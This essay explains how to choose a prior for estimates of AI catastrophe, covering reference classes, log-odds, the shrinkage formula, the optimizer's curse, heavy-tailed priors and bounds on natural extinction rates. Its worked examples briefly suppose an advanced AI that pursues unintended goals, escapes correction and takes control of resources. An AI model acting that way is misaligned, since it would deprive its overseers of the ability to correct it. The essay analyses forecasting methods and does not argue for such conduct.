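# Choosing a prior for estimates of AI catastrophe

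## Estimates of AI catastrophe and the priors proposed for them

People who study the risks of advanced AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, often estimate the probability that it causes a catastrophe. Because such a catastrophe has never happened, they base their estimates on reasoning about how such systems might come about, what the systems would do and whether anyone could stop them. These estimates are noisy, and careful people who know the same facts can differ by a factor of a hundred. The standard statistical remedy for noise is shrinkage, which moves an estimate part of the way toward a prior, the probability held before seeing the estimate. The noisier the estimate, the further it is moved.

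Suppose one person concludes from the arguments that the chance of AI catastrophe is 10%. A critic replies that such arguments are too weak to move anyone far from the base rate, the frequency with which similar things have happened before. If the base rate is one in a million, the critic's estimate will stay close to that and the two will disagree enormously, but if it is 5%, they will hardly disagree. The size of their disagreement therefore depends largely on which base rate the critic uses, and several have been proposed.

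The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people spent eight weeks in 2023 trying to persuade each other. Half were specialists worried about AI, and half were skeptics, mostly superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. At the end, the worried group's median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the skeptics' was 0.12%, about where they had begun. The groups had different starting points. The skeptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group began from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The worried group also put more trust in arguments with many steps, which the skeptics thought a poor guide to the future. Misunderstanding and doubts about the technology explain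 little of the gap, since each group could summarise the other's case well and both thought it very likely that AI would outperform humans in most economically relevant work by 2100.

### Priors, reference classes and log-odds

A probability can describe how often something happens, as with a die, or how strongly someone believes it will happen. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, note that research on existential risk mostly uses the second meaning. Under this approach, researchers start with a prior, either a single probability or a spread of them, and use Bayes' theorem to revise it as evidence comes in. In most sciences a poor prior does little harm, because new data eventually outweigh it. Beard and colleagues point out that evidence about human extinction is so sparse that the prior matters far more than usual.

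One way to find a prior is to look for a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the new one to suggest its probability. Someone estimating how long a kitchen renovation will take can plan it job by job or check how long the neighbours' renovations took. The neighbours' kitchens are the reference class, and the share of them that took more than three months is a base rate. This method is hard to apply to advanced AI because it belongs to many reference classes with very different base rates. It is an invention, something people say might wipe out humanity, and perhaps a new kind of intelligent agent.

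Comparing estimates of AI catastrophe requires a scale that keeps very small probabilities distinct. On a percentage scale, 0.1% and 0.01% both look close to zero, though the first is ten times the second. Log-odds separate them clearly. The log-odds of a probability p are the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it does not. For 10%, the odds are 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 9, and the log-odds are about −2.2.

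| Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | −2.20 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 9,999 | −9.21 |

An even chance has log-odds of zero, and at small probabilities each tenfold drop lowers the log-odds by about 2.3. The skeptics' 0.12% and the worried group's 20% are about 5.3 apart in log-odds.

Evidence is also additive on the log-odds scale, which is the main reason for using it. If an observation is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, by Bayes' theorem it adds 2.3 to the log-odds, whatever they were before. This raises a probability of 0.01% to about 0.1%, which gives a person little reason to change how they live, and raises a probability of 10% to about 53%.

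### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Estimates of "AI catastrophe" often refer to different outcomes. The narrowest is extinction, which means the death of all humans, or of nearly all in surveys that set a threshold such as fewer than 5,000 survivors.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or some other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, including permanent disempowerment. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves (2023) reviews the reasons for using a broader term than "extinction". Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only premature extinction is a catastrophe that matters for decisions. Some outcomes without extinction also look about as bad. A nuclear war might leave a small population at subsistence level and permanently end advanced civilisation, or a totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to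 take over the world for good. Greaves's working approach is to count any event at least nearly as bad as premature extinction. A difficulty for forecasters is that, if an existential catastrophe must actually destroy most of the future's value, people living just after a takeover could not be certain that one had occurred, because the regime might still fall.

A global catastrophe is an event, or a period of at most five years, in which more than 10% of people die. That is more than 800 million of the eight billion people alive today. The threshold is a convention, and *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* uses a much lower one of 1% of the world's population within a decade.

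These categories overlap without nesting. A pandemic could kill a fifth of humanity and leave a world that recovers within a century or two, which would be a global catastrophe and no more. In the other direction, people could hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they had permanently lost any say in their future, with no mass death at any point. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) deals with this by splitting the probability of an existential outcome E into two branches, one that runs through a specified catastrophe C and one that does not:

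P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E and not C)

A prior that somebody builds from records of mass death bears on the first branch. It is silent about the second.

In practice, people often conflate these outcomes. The organisers of a large 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", wording that Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, later put to 241 language models. A single answer to that question covers both extinction and disempowerment, so nobody can tell how much of the probability belongs to each. The popular shorthand "p(doom)" is even less precise. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, depending on the speaker. Figures can also change meaning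 when they are cited. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that humanity faced a one in six chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next hundred years, but *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives this as his probability of human extinction by 2100.

The gap between the skeptics and the worried specialists depends heavily on which outcome they are asked about. Their estimates differed more than a hundredfold on one question. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a broader set of bad outcomes that AI might cause within a thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the skeptics' median was 30% and the specialists' was 40%.

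### Why AI estimates count as speculative

The risk from asteroids is generally seen as less speculative than the risk from AI. Researchers can assume that impacts of a given size occur at a steady average rate, estimate the typical interval between past impacts, and convert it to a yearly probability. If such impacts came once in 100 million years on average, the chance in any one year would be one in 100 million. Beard and colleagues list other hazards that researchers have treated this way, including supervolcanic eruptions and space weather.

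For advanced AI there is no interval to measure. A common substitute is to break the catastrophe into steps, judge how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that someone builds advanced AI this century, a 50% chance that it then pursues goals its makers did not intend, a 50% chance that people fail to correct it in time, and a 50% chance that the damage is permanent. The product is 10%. A second person who finds each of the last three steps half as likely gets 1.25%, an eightfold difference that comes from modest disagreements no experiment so far could settle.

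Some critics conclude that estimating the probability of AI catastrophe is worthless. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the argument of the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary and so need extraordinary proof, and that without testable hypotheses they amount to a kind of religious speculation. This seems partly right, since an extinction forecast can't be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once", as Carl Sagan said of apocalyptic predictions in general. But the demand for extraordinary proof already assumes a prior, because calling a claim extraordinary means giving it a very low probability before hearing the argument. Andreessen's critics are entitled to ask where that probability came from.

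Estimates of other risks also depend on judgement, even when they use data. Estimating the chance that a very large asteroid impact would cause human extinction, for example, requires a judgement about who would survive, because there is no precedent. Modelling leaves even more room for judgement. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza might start a global pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million. Asteroid estimates are better than AI estimates because counted events constrain much of the calculation, while almost nothing constrains AI estimates in this way.

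### The candidates

Writers on the subject have proposed several places to get a prior from:

- The natural record gives the rates at which humans' relatives and other species have died out, and the frequency of hazards such as asteroid impacts and great plagues.
- The effects of newly capable species give the share of existing species that disappeared after a more capable one arrived, as when humans reached the Americas or when mammal predators reached islands full of birds.
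- The record of dangerous technologies gives a count of past inventions that might reasonably have looked like threats to human survival, none of which has ended it.
- Surveys give the probabilities that AI researchers, risk specialists and superforecasters themselves state, as in the tournament that Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*.
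- A mixture prior is a weighted combination of some or all of these.

A more exotic proposal is the doomsday argument, which several philosophers developed independently. It is based on treating a person alive today as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. Such a draw is unlikely to fall among the very first few, so the number of humans still to come is probably not vastly larger than the number born so far. Beard and colleagues mention that the argument can inform a prior about human extinction from all causes. Estimates based on it vary widely, from less than a 2.5% chance of extinction within 5,100 years to a 20% chance within a century.

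### Freitas-Groff's collection of reference classes

Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (May 2023) tries to collect the available reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), which to his knowledge nobody had done before. He has a doctorate in economics from Stanford and works on AI grants at Longview Philanthropy, according to its staff page, *Dr Zach Freitas-Groff*.

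His aim was to find a starting point from which people could then adjust. He started with reference classes for several reasons. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that forecasts from similar past cases are much more likely to be realistic than forecasts from the details of the case at hand, and Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner later reported that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate. Most people are also bad at judging probabilities close to zero, and a base rate at least puts them in roughly the right range. His last reason was that many arguments about AI are really about intelligence in general, such as the claim that an intelligent agent will try to preserve itself and gather resources, whatever it ultimately wants. If that is true, it ought to hold for intelligent animals as well, and we can check how they have behaved.

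Besides known extinction threats, intelligent species and past inventions, he looked at the power of governments and corporations, accidents involving existing AI systems, and recalls of cars, drugs and meat. He found the accidents and recalls much less informative. Where the data allowed, he estimated the chance of extinction over ten years, over fifty years and per occurrence of the event.

Freitas-Groff found that the prior for human extinction from AI by 2070 lies anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one reads and combines the reference classes. His averages run from about 0.03% to about 4%, varying with the method of averaging. In log-odds, the full range runs from −9.2 to −1.6, which is wider than the gap between the skeptics and the worried specialists. The skeptics' 0.12% falls inside the range and the specialists' 20% just above it, though both groups were forecasting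 existential catastrophe by 2100, not extinction by 2070. Freitas-Groff concluded from the spread that the risk is not a "Pascal's mugging" (philosophers' term for a demand that people act on a minuscule probability because the stakes are so large) and that most reference classes do not support odds of extinction above one half.

Besides extinction, he also estimated what share of the resources now available to humans AI would come to control, and got priors between 5% and 60%. This "takeover" is broader than existential catastrophe, since AI that controlled a great deal might leave people better off, while extinction is narrower. He therefore expected the existential risk to fall between the two sets of figures.

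The study won one of two second prizes in a contest that the grantmaker Open Philanthropy held to find challenges to its own views on AI. Schukraft (2023) reported 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* and warned that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries. Freitas-Groff called his study "a rough, non-academic exercise" and admitted to playing "a bit fast and loose" with the exact model in places. He said he had used personal judgement to choose the cases, define what to measure and set the weights. He asked readers not to treat the priors as the final word, and invited them to copy his spreadsheet and try other weights.

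## How shrinkage works and why the prior can decide the result

The website BeerAdvocate ranks beers by its readers' ratings. An obscure beer with three reviews, all of them five stars, has a perfect average, but three reviews are weak evidence. In 2011 the site handled this by adding ten imaginary reviews at 3.66 stars, the average across its whole list, to every beer's real ones. Under that rule the obscure beer scores about 3.97, while a beer with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes the rule in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), and argues that people should treat other rough estimates in much the same way.

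An estimate of AI catastrophe has no reviews to count, so anyone who wants to shrink it needs another measure of how much to trust it. The usual measure is its noise, the typical size of its error in log-odds. "Error" is hard to define here because the catastrophe will either happen or not, and 10% matches neither outcome. In *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011), Luke Muehlhauser handles a similar problem by defining the "true" value of an option as the value someone would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. The equivalent for AI is the probability that a careful person would reach after unlimited thought about all the existing evidence. Noise is then the typical distance between an actual estimate and that ideal one.

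### Deriving the weighted average

We write θ for the ideal log-odds. Before hearing any estimate, a person has a prior for θ, which we assume is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with centre m and standard deviation (SD) s. About two thirds of the probability lies within one SD of the centre. The person then hears an estimate y, which equals θ plus an error. The errors also follow a normal distribution, with centre zero and SD n.

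By Bayes' theorem, the probability of each value of θ after hearing the estimate is proportional to its prior probability times the chance of getting the estimate y if that value were the true one:

exp(−(θ − m)²/2s²) × exp(−(y − θ)²/2n²)

Multiplying the two terms adds their exponents. The sum is still quadratic in θ, so the result is another bell curve. Its peak, which is also its median, is where the slope of the exponent is zero:

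(m − θ)/s² + (y − θ)/n² = 0

Solving for θ gives the shrinkage formula:

θ = w × y + (1 − w) × m, where w = s²/(s² + n²)

The result is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior. The weight on the estimate, w, is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the noise variance (a variance is an SD squared). The variance of the new curve is s²n²/(s² + n²), which is smaller than either the prior variance or the noise variance. Karnofsky's essay relies on the same result. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked it out for the essay.

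BeerAdvocate's rule has the same form. A beer with v reviews gets a weight of v/(v + 10) on its own average, because averaging v reviews divides their noise variance by v. The ten represents the ratio of the noise variance of a single review to the variance in true quality across beers. The site gave no reason for choosing ten. Karnofsky believed that it had once used a larger number, and that lesser-known beers overtook mainstream ones when it switched.

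The estimate's weight depends only on the ratio of the two SDs. If the noise SD is twice the prior SD, the estimate gets a weight of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, whether the SDs are 2 and 1 or 6 and 3. A very uncertain estimate can therefore deserve a lot of weight if the prior is even more uncertain.

### One estimate and four priors

Suppose someone's arguments lead them to a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, which is −2.20 in log-odds. Let the noise SD be 2. If the ideal figure were 10%, about two thirds of such estimates would then fall between 1.5% and 45%, which seems a realistic spread for careful people reasoning about something unprecedented. Let the prior SD be 1, so that a prior centred on 4% puts about two thirds of its probability between 1.5% and 10%.

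With that prior, the calculation is 0.2 × (−2.20) + 0.8 × (−3.18) = −2.98, which converts back to 4.8%. The table repeats the calculation for priors with three other centres. All four centres are of the size that the natural record, the record of earlier technologies, and surveys suggest. The last two columns use a less noisy estimate (SD 1.5) and a wider prior (SD 2), which raises the weight on the estimate from 0.2 to 4/(4 + 2.25), or 0.64.

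| Prior centre | Log-odds | Median, weight 0.2 | Mean, weight 0.2 | Median, weight 0.64 | Mean, weight 0.64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0115% | −9.07 | 0.045% | 0.07% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.38% | −5.57 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.6% |
| 4% | −3.18 | 4.8% | 6.6% | 7.2% | 11.3% |
| 5% | −2.94 | 5.8% | 7.8% | 7.8% | 12.0% |

With the lower weight, the medians run from 0.045% to 5.8%, more than a hundredfold difference, although everyone heard the same estimate and trusted it equally. Changing the estimate matters much less. If we keep the prior at 0.38%, lowering the estimate from 10% to 1% reduces the median from 0.7% to about 0.5%, and raising the estimate to 50% increases the median to 1.1%.

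With the higher weight, the medians differ by a factor of only about eight. The choice between 0.0115% and 4% still matters, though the choice between 4% and 5% hardly does.

Shrinkage can raise an estimate of catastrophe as well as lower it. With a prior centred on 4% and a weight of 0.2, someone whose arguments led them to 0.01% should end up at about 1.2%.

### Why the mean is higher than the median

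The shrunken result is a distribution of probabilities, and its mean is higher than its median. With the prior centred on 4% and the lower weight, the distribution is centred at −2.98 in log-odds, with an SD of 0.89. The median probability is therefore 4.8%. One SD above the centre is 11.0%, and one SD below is 2.0%. Both are equally far from the centre in log-odds, but 11.0% is 6.2 percentage points above the median, while 2.0% is only 2.8 points below it. Because of this asymmetry, the mean is 6.6%.

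The mean is the number to use for placing a bet or calculating expected deaths. If someone thinks a coin has either a 2% or an 11% chance of landing heads, and considers the two equally likely, they should bet as though the chance were 6.5%.

The same asymmetry can produce a result that looks like a mistake. In the table, a prior centred on 4% and an estimate of 10% combine to give a mean of 11.3%, which is higher than both. This happens because 4% is only the prior's median. With an SD of 2, the prior's mean is about 12%, because it allows some chance that the risk is very high. So a person who would bet at 4% before hearing any arguments should centre a prior this wide below 4%. The median and mean are close for a narrow prior, but it's easy to confuse them when turning a base rate into a bell curve.

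### Karnofsky's argument against literal estimates

Karnofsky, writing about charity, objected to donors who multiplied several guesses about a programme, got an enormous value per dollar, and treated it as decisive. They often conceded that the figure was very rough but said it was as likely to be too low as too high, so the roughness cancelled out. Some argued that charities working to prevent sudden human extinction must be the best to support, because so much is at stake that "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough.

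He replied that roughness doesn't cancel out once there is a prior. Toby Ord gave an example in the comments. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, so if someone scores 150 on one test, we should expect a lower score on another, even if the first test was fair. This is because high scorers are usually lucky as well as clever, and their luck doesn't carry over to the next test.

Karnofsky applied this to a Pascal's mugging in which a stranger threatens some enormous harm unless you hand over a few dollars. Let the prior for the value of an action have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, in whatever units make that true. Someone now says that paying the mugger is worth X, but the estimate is so rough that the right value could easily be 0 or 2X. That makes the noise SD equal to X. The weight on the claim is 1/(1 + X²), the prior contributes nothing because its mean is zero, and the adjusted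 value is

X × 1/(1 + X²) = X/(X² + 1)

When X is 1, the adjusted value is 0.5. It falls to 0.4 when X is 2, to about 0.1 when X is 10 and to about 0.01 when X is 100. Beyond X = 1, a larger claim has a lower adjusted value. The common way of being cautious is to assume a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless and multiply by the remaining 0.01%. For a claim of 10,000, that leaves a value of 1, while Karnofsky's formula leaves 0.0001.

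The striking part of this result depends on assuming that noise grows in proportion to the claim. If the noise SD stayed at 2, the adjusted value would be a fifth of X however large X was, and a big enough claim would win again. The assumption is reasonable for a mugger, who can name a large number as easily as a small one.

This assumption is harder to justify for AI. On the log-odds scale, it would mean that the noise in an estimate equals the estimate's distance from the listener's prior. A 10% estimate is 6.9 units away from a prior of 0.0115%, so with a prior SD of 1 the result would be about 0.013%, almost unchanged from the prior. But an estimate's distance from one listener's prior is little guide to how carefully someone made it. The same 10% would be treated as very noisy for this listener but fairly precise for one who started at 4%. The noise figure should be based on how people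 produced the estimate. Karnofsky's formula in its dramatic form then no longer applies, though ordinary shrinkage does.

Ord agreed that people should shrink their estimates but thought a normal prior was wrong for the mugger. Karnofsky replied that a normal or log-normal prior (one in which the logarithm of the value is normally distributed) was a more reasonable approximation for cases like existential risk than Ord thought. He added that most of his own argument didn't depend on using either prior.

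### Estimates that people notice because they are high

Another reason to distrust a high estimate is the way it was selected. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, show that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if each estimate is unbiased on its own. The option with the highest estimate tends to be both good and overestimated.

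Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent errors with an SD of 1. The highest estimate will be 0.85 on average, all of it error. The effect weakens when the true values differ, because the best option then usually gets the highest estimate without a lucky error. According to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, the average disappointment is 0.54 when the true values are one SD apart, not 0.22 as the original article stated, and 0.07 when they are three SDs apart.

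The statistician Andrew Gelman published similar results with two colleagues in 2007 without knowing of Smith and Winkler's work. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), he stresses that choosing the option with the highest estimate can be a sensible decision. The mistake is to expect that option to be as good as its estimate.

The problem gets worse when some estimates are much noisier than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among 30 programmes. Half were "grounded", with errors half as large as the real differences between programmes, and half were "speculative", with errors twice as large as those differences, but the two kinds were equally good on average. An evaluator who took the highest estimate chose a speculative programme 93% of the time, and at least one grounded programme was usually better than the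 one chosen. After shrinkage, with a weight of 0.8 on grounded estimates and 0.2 on speculative ones, the evaluator chose a grounded programme 90% of the time and saved more lives on average.

If an argument-based estimate of AI catastrophe has a noise SD of 2 and the prior has an SD of 1, the noise SD is twice the prior SD, the same ratio as for titotal's speculative programmes. So a person who compares possible disasters and picks AI because its estimate is the highest has reason to worry about the optimiser's curse. Asteroid estimates have far less room for a large upward error.

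However, once this person has shrunk each estimate toward a suitable prior, they don't need to lower the estimates further. They picked AI using only the estimates, which the formula already takes into account. In titotal's simulations, the shrunken estimate for the top programme was too high about as often as it was too low. A critic who shrinks an estimate of AI risk and then lowers it again "for the optimizer's curse" corrects for the same error twice.

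A different problem arises when many people estimate the same risk and only the highest figure circulates. Suppose ten people each have an ideal figure of 0.5%, but their estimates have independent noise with an SD of 2 in log-odds. The highest of ten such errors averages about 1.54 SDs, or 3.1 in log-odds, so the highest estimate will typically be close to 10%. Shrinking that figure as if it were the only estimate isn't enough, because the nine lower estimates are also evidence and need to be found.

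The curse doesn't apply to someone who decides to study AI risk before knowing the answer and reports whatever they find. Their estimate still needs shrinking because it is noisy, but nobody selected it for being high.

### When the tails are heavy

With the narrow prior centred on 0.0115% and a weight of 0.2, an estimate would have to be 99.9998% to raise the median to 1%. That seems wrong as a description of an open mind. It happens because the bell curve falls extremely fast away from its centre. At the 10% estimate, which is 6.9 units from the centre, this prior is about 18 billion times lower than at its peak.

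A heavy-tailed distribution falls away much more slowly. The Cauchy distribution, for example, looks like a bell curve near the middle but has far more probability at the extremes. A Cauchy prior with the same centre and the same middle 50% range as the normal prior is only about a hundred times lower at the 10% estimate than at its peak.

The shapes of the distributions matter when the prior and the estimate are far apart. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews fifty years of work on such conflicts. With normal distributions, the result is a compromise that may be implausible under both the prior and the estimate. With heavy tails, the result typically moves toward one of them as the conflict grows, and the other loses some or all of its influence. The one with the heavier tails generally loses influence, because heavier tails give more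 probability to large errors.

The effect on the running example is large:

| Shape of the prior | Shape of the noise | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.045% |
| Cauchy | Normal | about 2% |
| Normal | Cauchy | about 0.016% |

All three rows use a prior centred on 0.0115% and an estimate of 10%, and the curves have the same widths in the middle, but the answers differ by more than a hundredfold. With a heavy-tailed prior, the distant estimate pulls the answer far from the prior's centre, while heavy-tailed noise leaves the answer almost at that centre.

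Statisticians often want the first of these effects. Gagnon (2021) describes heavy-tailed priors as the typical way to stop a mistaken prior from distorting the results when data contradict it. Another way is to admit openly that the prior might be irrelevant. *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools* (2019) describes a method for drawing on earlier studies, in which the analyst adds a vague component to the prior and gives it a weight equal to the chance that the earlier studies have no bearing on the new one. (This is a simple kind of mixture prior.)

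There are good reasons to use both a heavy-tailed prior for AI and heavy-tailed noise. Someone who starts from the rate at which species go extinct should allow some chance that advanced AI has nothing in common with the hazards that kill species, which supports a heavy-tailed prior. The noise may have heavy tails because an argument with many steps can be slightly wrong at each step, which produces ordinary errors, or can rest on a confusion that makes its conclusion worthless. Being unsure how noisy an estimate is also gives the noise heavier tails. When a figure is far from what someone expected, a natural explanation is that its author's method was worse than they had assumed.

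Someone who thinks that either the argument contains some mistake or the danger is real can end up with a distribution that has two humps, one near the prior and one near the estimate. A number halfway between them describes neither possibility. I expect many people who think about AI risk to recognise this state of mind.

### Where the noise figure comes from

The calculations above assumed a noise SD of 2. The best way to find the real figure would be to compare many past estimates with what happened. As titotal points out about charities, good records of this kind exist mainly where the uncertainty was already small. There are none for AI catastrophe, because no such estimate has resolved, and if a catastrophe did happen, there might be no survivors to record it.

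The choice of noise SD matters a good deal. For a prior centred on 0.38% with an SD of 1, the 10% estimate gives a posterior median of 2.0% if the noise SD is 1, and 0.5% if it is 3.

One substitute is to look at how much people disagree. The skeptics and the worried specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's project ended up 5.3 apart in log-odds. If two people's errors are independent and equally large, the difference between their estimates has an SD about 1.4 times that of each error, so a typical gap of 5.3 would suggest a noise SD of nearly 4. That is probably too high for the noise in the arguments, since the gap also reflects the two groups' different priors, which the formula is meant to treat separately. Disagreement can also understate the noise, since friends who have read the same books may agree closely and all be wrong.

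Another approach is to estimate the noise from the steps of an argument. Suppose an estimate multiplies four probabilities, and each is typically wrong by a factor of two, or about 0.7 on the logarithmic scale. If the four errors are independent, they partly cancel and the total noise is about 1.4. If they are all in the same direction, perhaps because the author is a pessimist, they add up to 2.8. A noise SD of 2 lies between these, so it is a reasonable guess, though it depends on the factor of two, which is also a guess.

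Asking more people also helps less when their errors are shared, as when they repeat the same argument. Karnofsky gives more credence to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, and the formula shows why. Suppose ten people each give an estimate of 10% with a noise SD of 2, and we use the prior centred on 0.38%. If their errors are independent, the noise variance of the average falls from 4 to 0.4, and the median rises from 0.7% to 4.1%. If their errors have a correlation of one half, the variance falls only to 2.2, and the median rises to 1.1%.

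The SD of the prior is just as hard to determine. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's essay, started from a published estimate that one kind of health programme could save a life for about $100, and assumed this was among the best 5% of programmes. If the middle 95% of programmes differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of ten, a typical one would save a life for about $260. If they differed by a factor of ten thousand, a typical one would save a life for $4,500. Barry thought different assumptions about this spread might explain much of the disagreement between GiveWell and another charity evaluator.

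### The objection that the formula hides guesses

Because so many of the inputs are guesses, the formula may not achieve anything. Chris Smith, formerly the point person on GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses, argues in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) that it often doesn't. He borrows the writer David Chapman's term "wrong-way reduction" for replacing a hard problem with an apparently simple solution that turns out to be harder than the problem, usually because it requires something nobody has. In this case, nobody has a well-founded prior.

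Chris Smith accepts that shrinkage may work very well for an organisation with plenty of data on past forecasts and their results. He objects when people lack that data and use a hunch instead. He describes trying to estimate the chance that someone will develop a working computer emulation of a human brain in his lifetime. He thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He argues that putting such a guess into Bayes' theorem makes it look like the same kind of number as the chance of a coin landing heads, which it isn't. He also doesn't think that giving every possibility the same probability would help, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution."

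Karnofsky had already conceded much of this. He wrote that people can rarely make the adjustment well with an explicit calculation, and that he preferred to state his intuition as an intuition. Amodei said in the comments that the mathematics was meant to show that literal estimates mislead, and that using it for a precise computation would be much harder. Chris Smith finds this position odd. He argues that if Karnofsky's intuition amounts to a prior, Karnofsky could write it down and do the calculation, and that if it doesn't, Karnofsky is using ordinary good judgement and shouldn't call it Bayesian.

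The main reply is that people who refuse to calculate still make the same guesses implicitly. Someone who hears 10% and continues to believe 0.05% has given the argument very little weight. Someone who hears 10% and believes 10% has treated the estimate as free of noise, or has a prior so wide that it hardly affects the result. As titotal argues, relying on gut feeling adds new sources of error, and rankings based on it also suffer from the optimizer's curse. But titotal also grants that correcting for the curse adds errors and could make matters worse.

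The objection seems right about any single shrunken figure. An estimate of 0.74% for the chance of AI catastrophe mostly reflects the choice of a centre, two SDs and the shape of two curves. Chris Smith himself advises trying several models and trusting conclusions that hold up under most of them, and the formula makes this easy. Running it with different inputs, as in the table of four priors, shows which disagreements matter.

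## Extinction and mass death in the natural and human record

The lowest of the four priors in the previous section is centred on 0.0115%. That figure derives from the observation that humans have survived for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this observation to set an upper limit on the yearly chance of human extinction from all natural causes together. The survival record also covers hazards that nobody has thought of, which adding up separate estimates for each known hazard could miss.

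### How long survival limits the risk

Suppose the chance of extinction is m in every year. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − m, and the chance of surviving T years is

(1 − m)^T

For small m this is almost exactly e^(−mT), the form Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use. If m were 1 in 1 million, a species would have an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years. If m were 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 1 in 490 million. Our survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against the higher rate but hardly any against the lower one.

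How improbable must survival be before we reject a rate? There is no correct answer, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give results for several thresholds. If we reject only those rates that would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, we can exclude anything above about 1 in 14,000 a year. They call this bound nearly certain. If we reject rates that would have given it less than a one-in-ten chance, we can exclude anything above 1 in 87,000, with what they call modest confidence. Longer records give tighter bounds:

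| Start of the record | Years | Bound at the one-in-a-million threshold | Bound at the one-in-ten threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 14,000 (0.7% a century) | 1 in 87,000 (0.115% a century) |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 23,000 (0.44%) | 1 in 137,000 (0.073%) |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 42,000 (0.24%) | 1 in 256,000 (0.039%) |
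| First members of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 140,000 (0.07%) | 1 in 870,000 (0.0115%) |

The thresholds are easy to misread. The one-in-ten threshold doesn't mean that there is a 90% chance the true rate is below 1 in 87,000. It means that at any higher rate, fewer than one in ten species like ours would have lasted 200,000 years. (The two statements do agree for someone who began by treating all rates as equally likely.)

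The last row of the table also depends on a looser idea of survival, because it counts the two million years that our lineage has lasted, although most species in that lineage are gone. *Homo erectus* died out after more than 1.7 million years, and the Neanderthals died out too. Someone who cares whether our own species survives has better reason to use the first two rows.

### Checks against other species and known hazards

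Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compared their bounds with the extinction record of other species. Their highest estimate for mammals, from fossils, is 1.8 extinctions per million species a year, or a yearly chance of about 1 in 560,000 for each species. Estimates from DNA-based family trees of mammals are far lower. The usual benchmark across all species has been one extinction per million species a year, but De Vos, Joppa and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating the normal background rate of species extinction*, argue that the typical rate before humans was closer to a tenth of that. Among hominins (humans and their extinct relatives), the median species lasted about 970,000 years, an estimate corrected for gaps in the fossil record. The fossil record shows 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, about one every 30 million years.

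All these rates are well below 1 in 87,000 a year. The highest mammal estimate is above the tightest bound, 1 in 870,000, but the conflict is mild because a lineage with the mammal rate would still have about a 3% chance of lasting two million years.

Known hazards also fit the bounds, with one apparent exception. By one estimate, volcanic eruptions that throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen about every 17,000 years, which is more often than the 1 in 87,000 bound would allow if each one killed everyone. Humans have probably lived through about a dozen. The largest of the past two million years was at Toba in Indonesia, about 74,000 years ago. More recent evidence counts against the earlier view that it nearly wiped humanity out. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after it, and Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, cites signs of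 survival in India and climate models in which inhabited parts of Africa cooled by less than 4°C.

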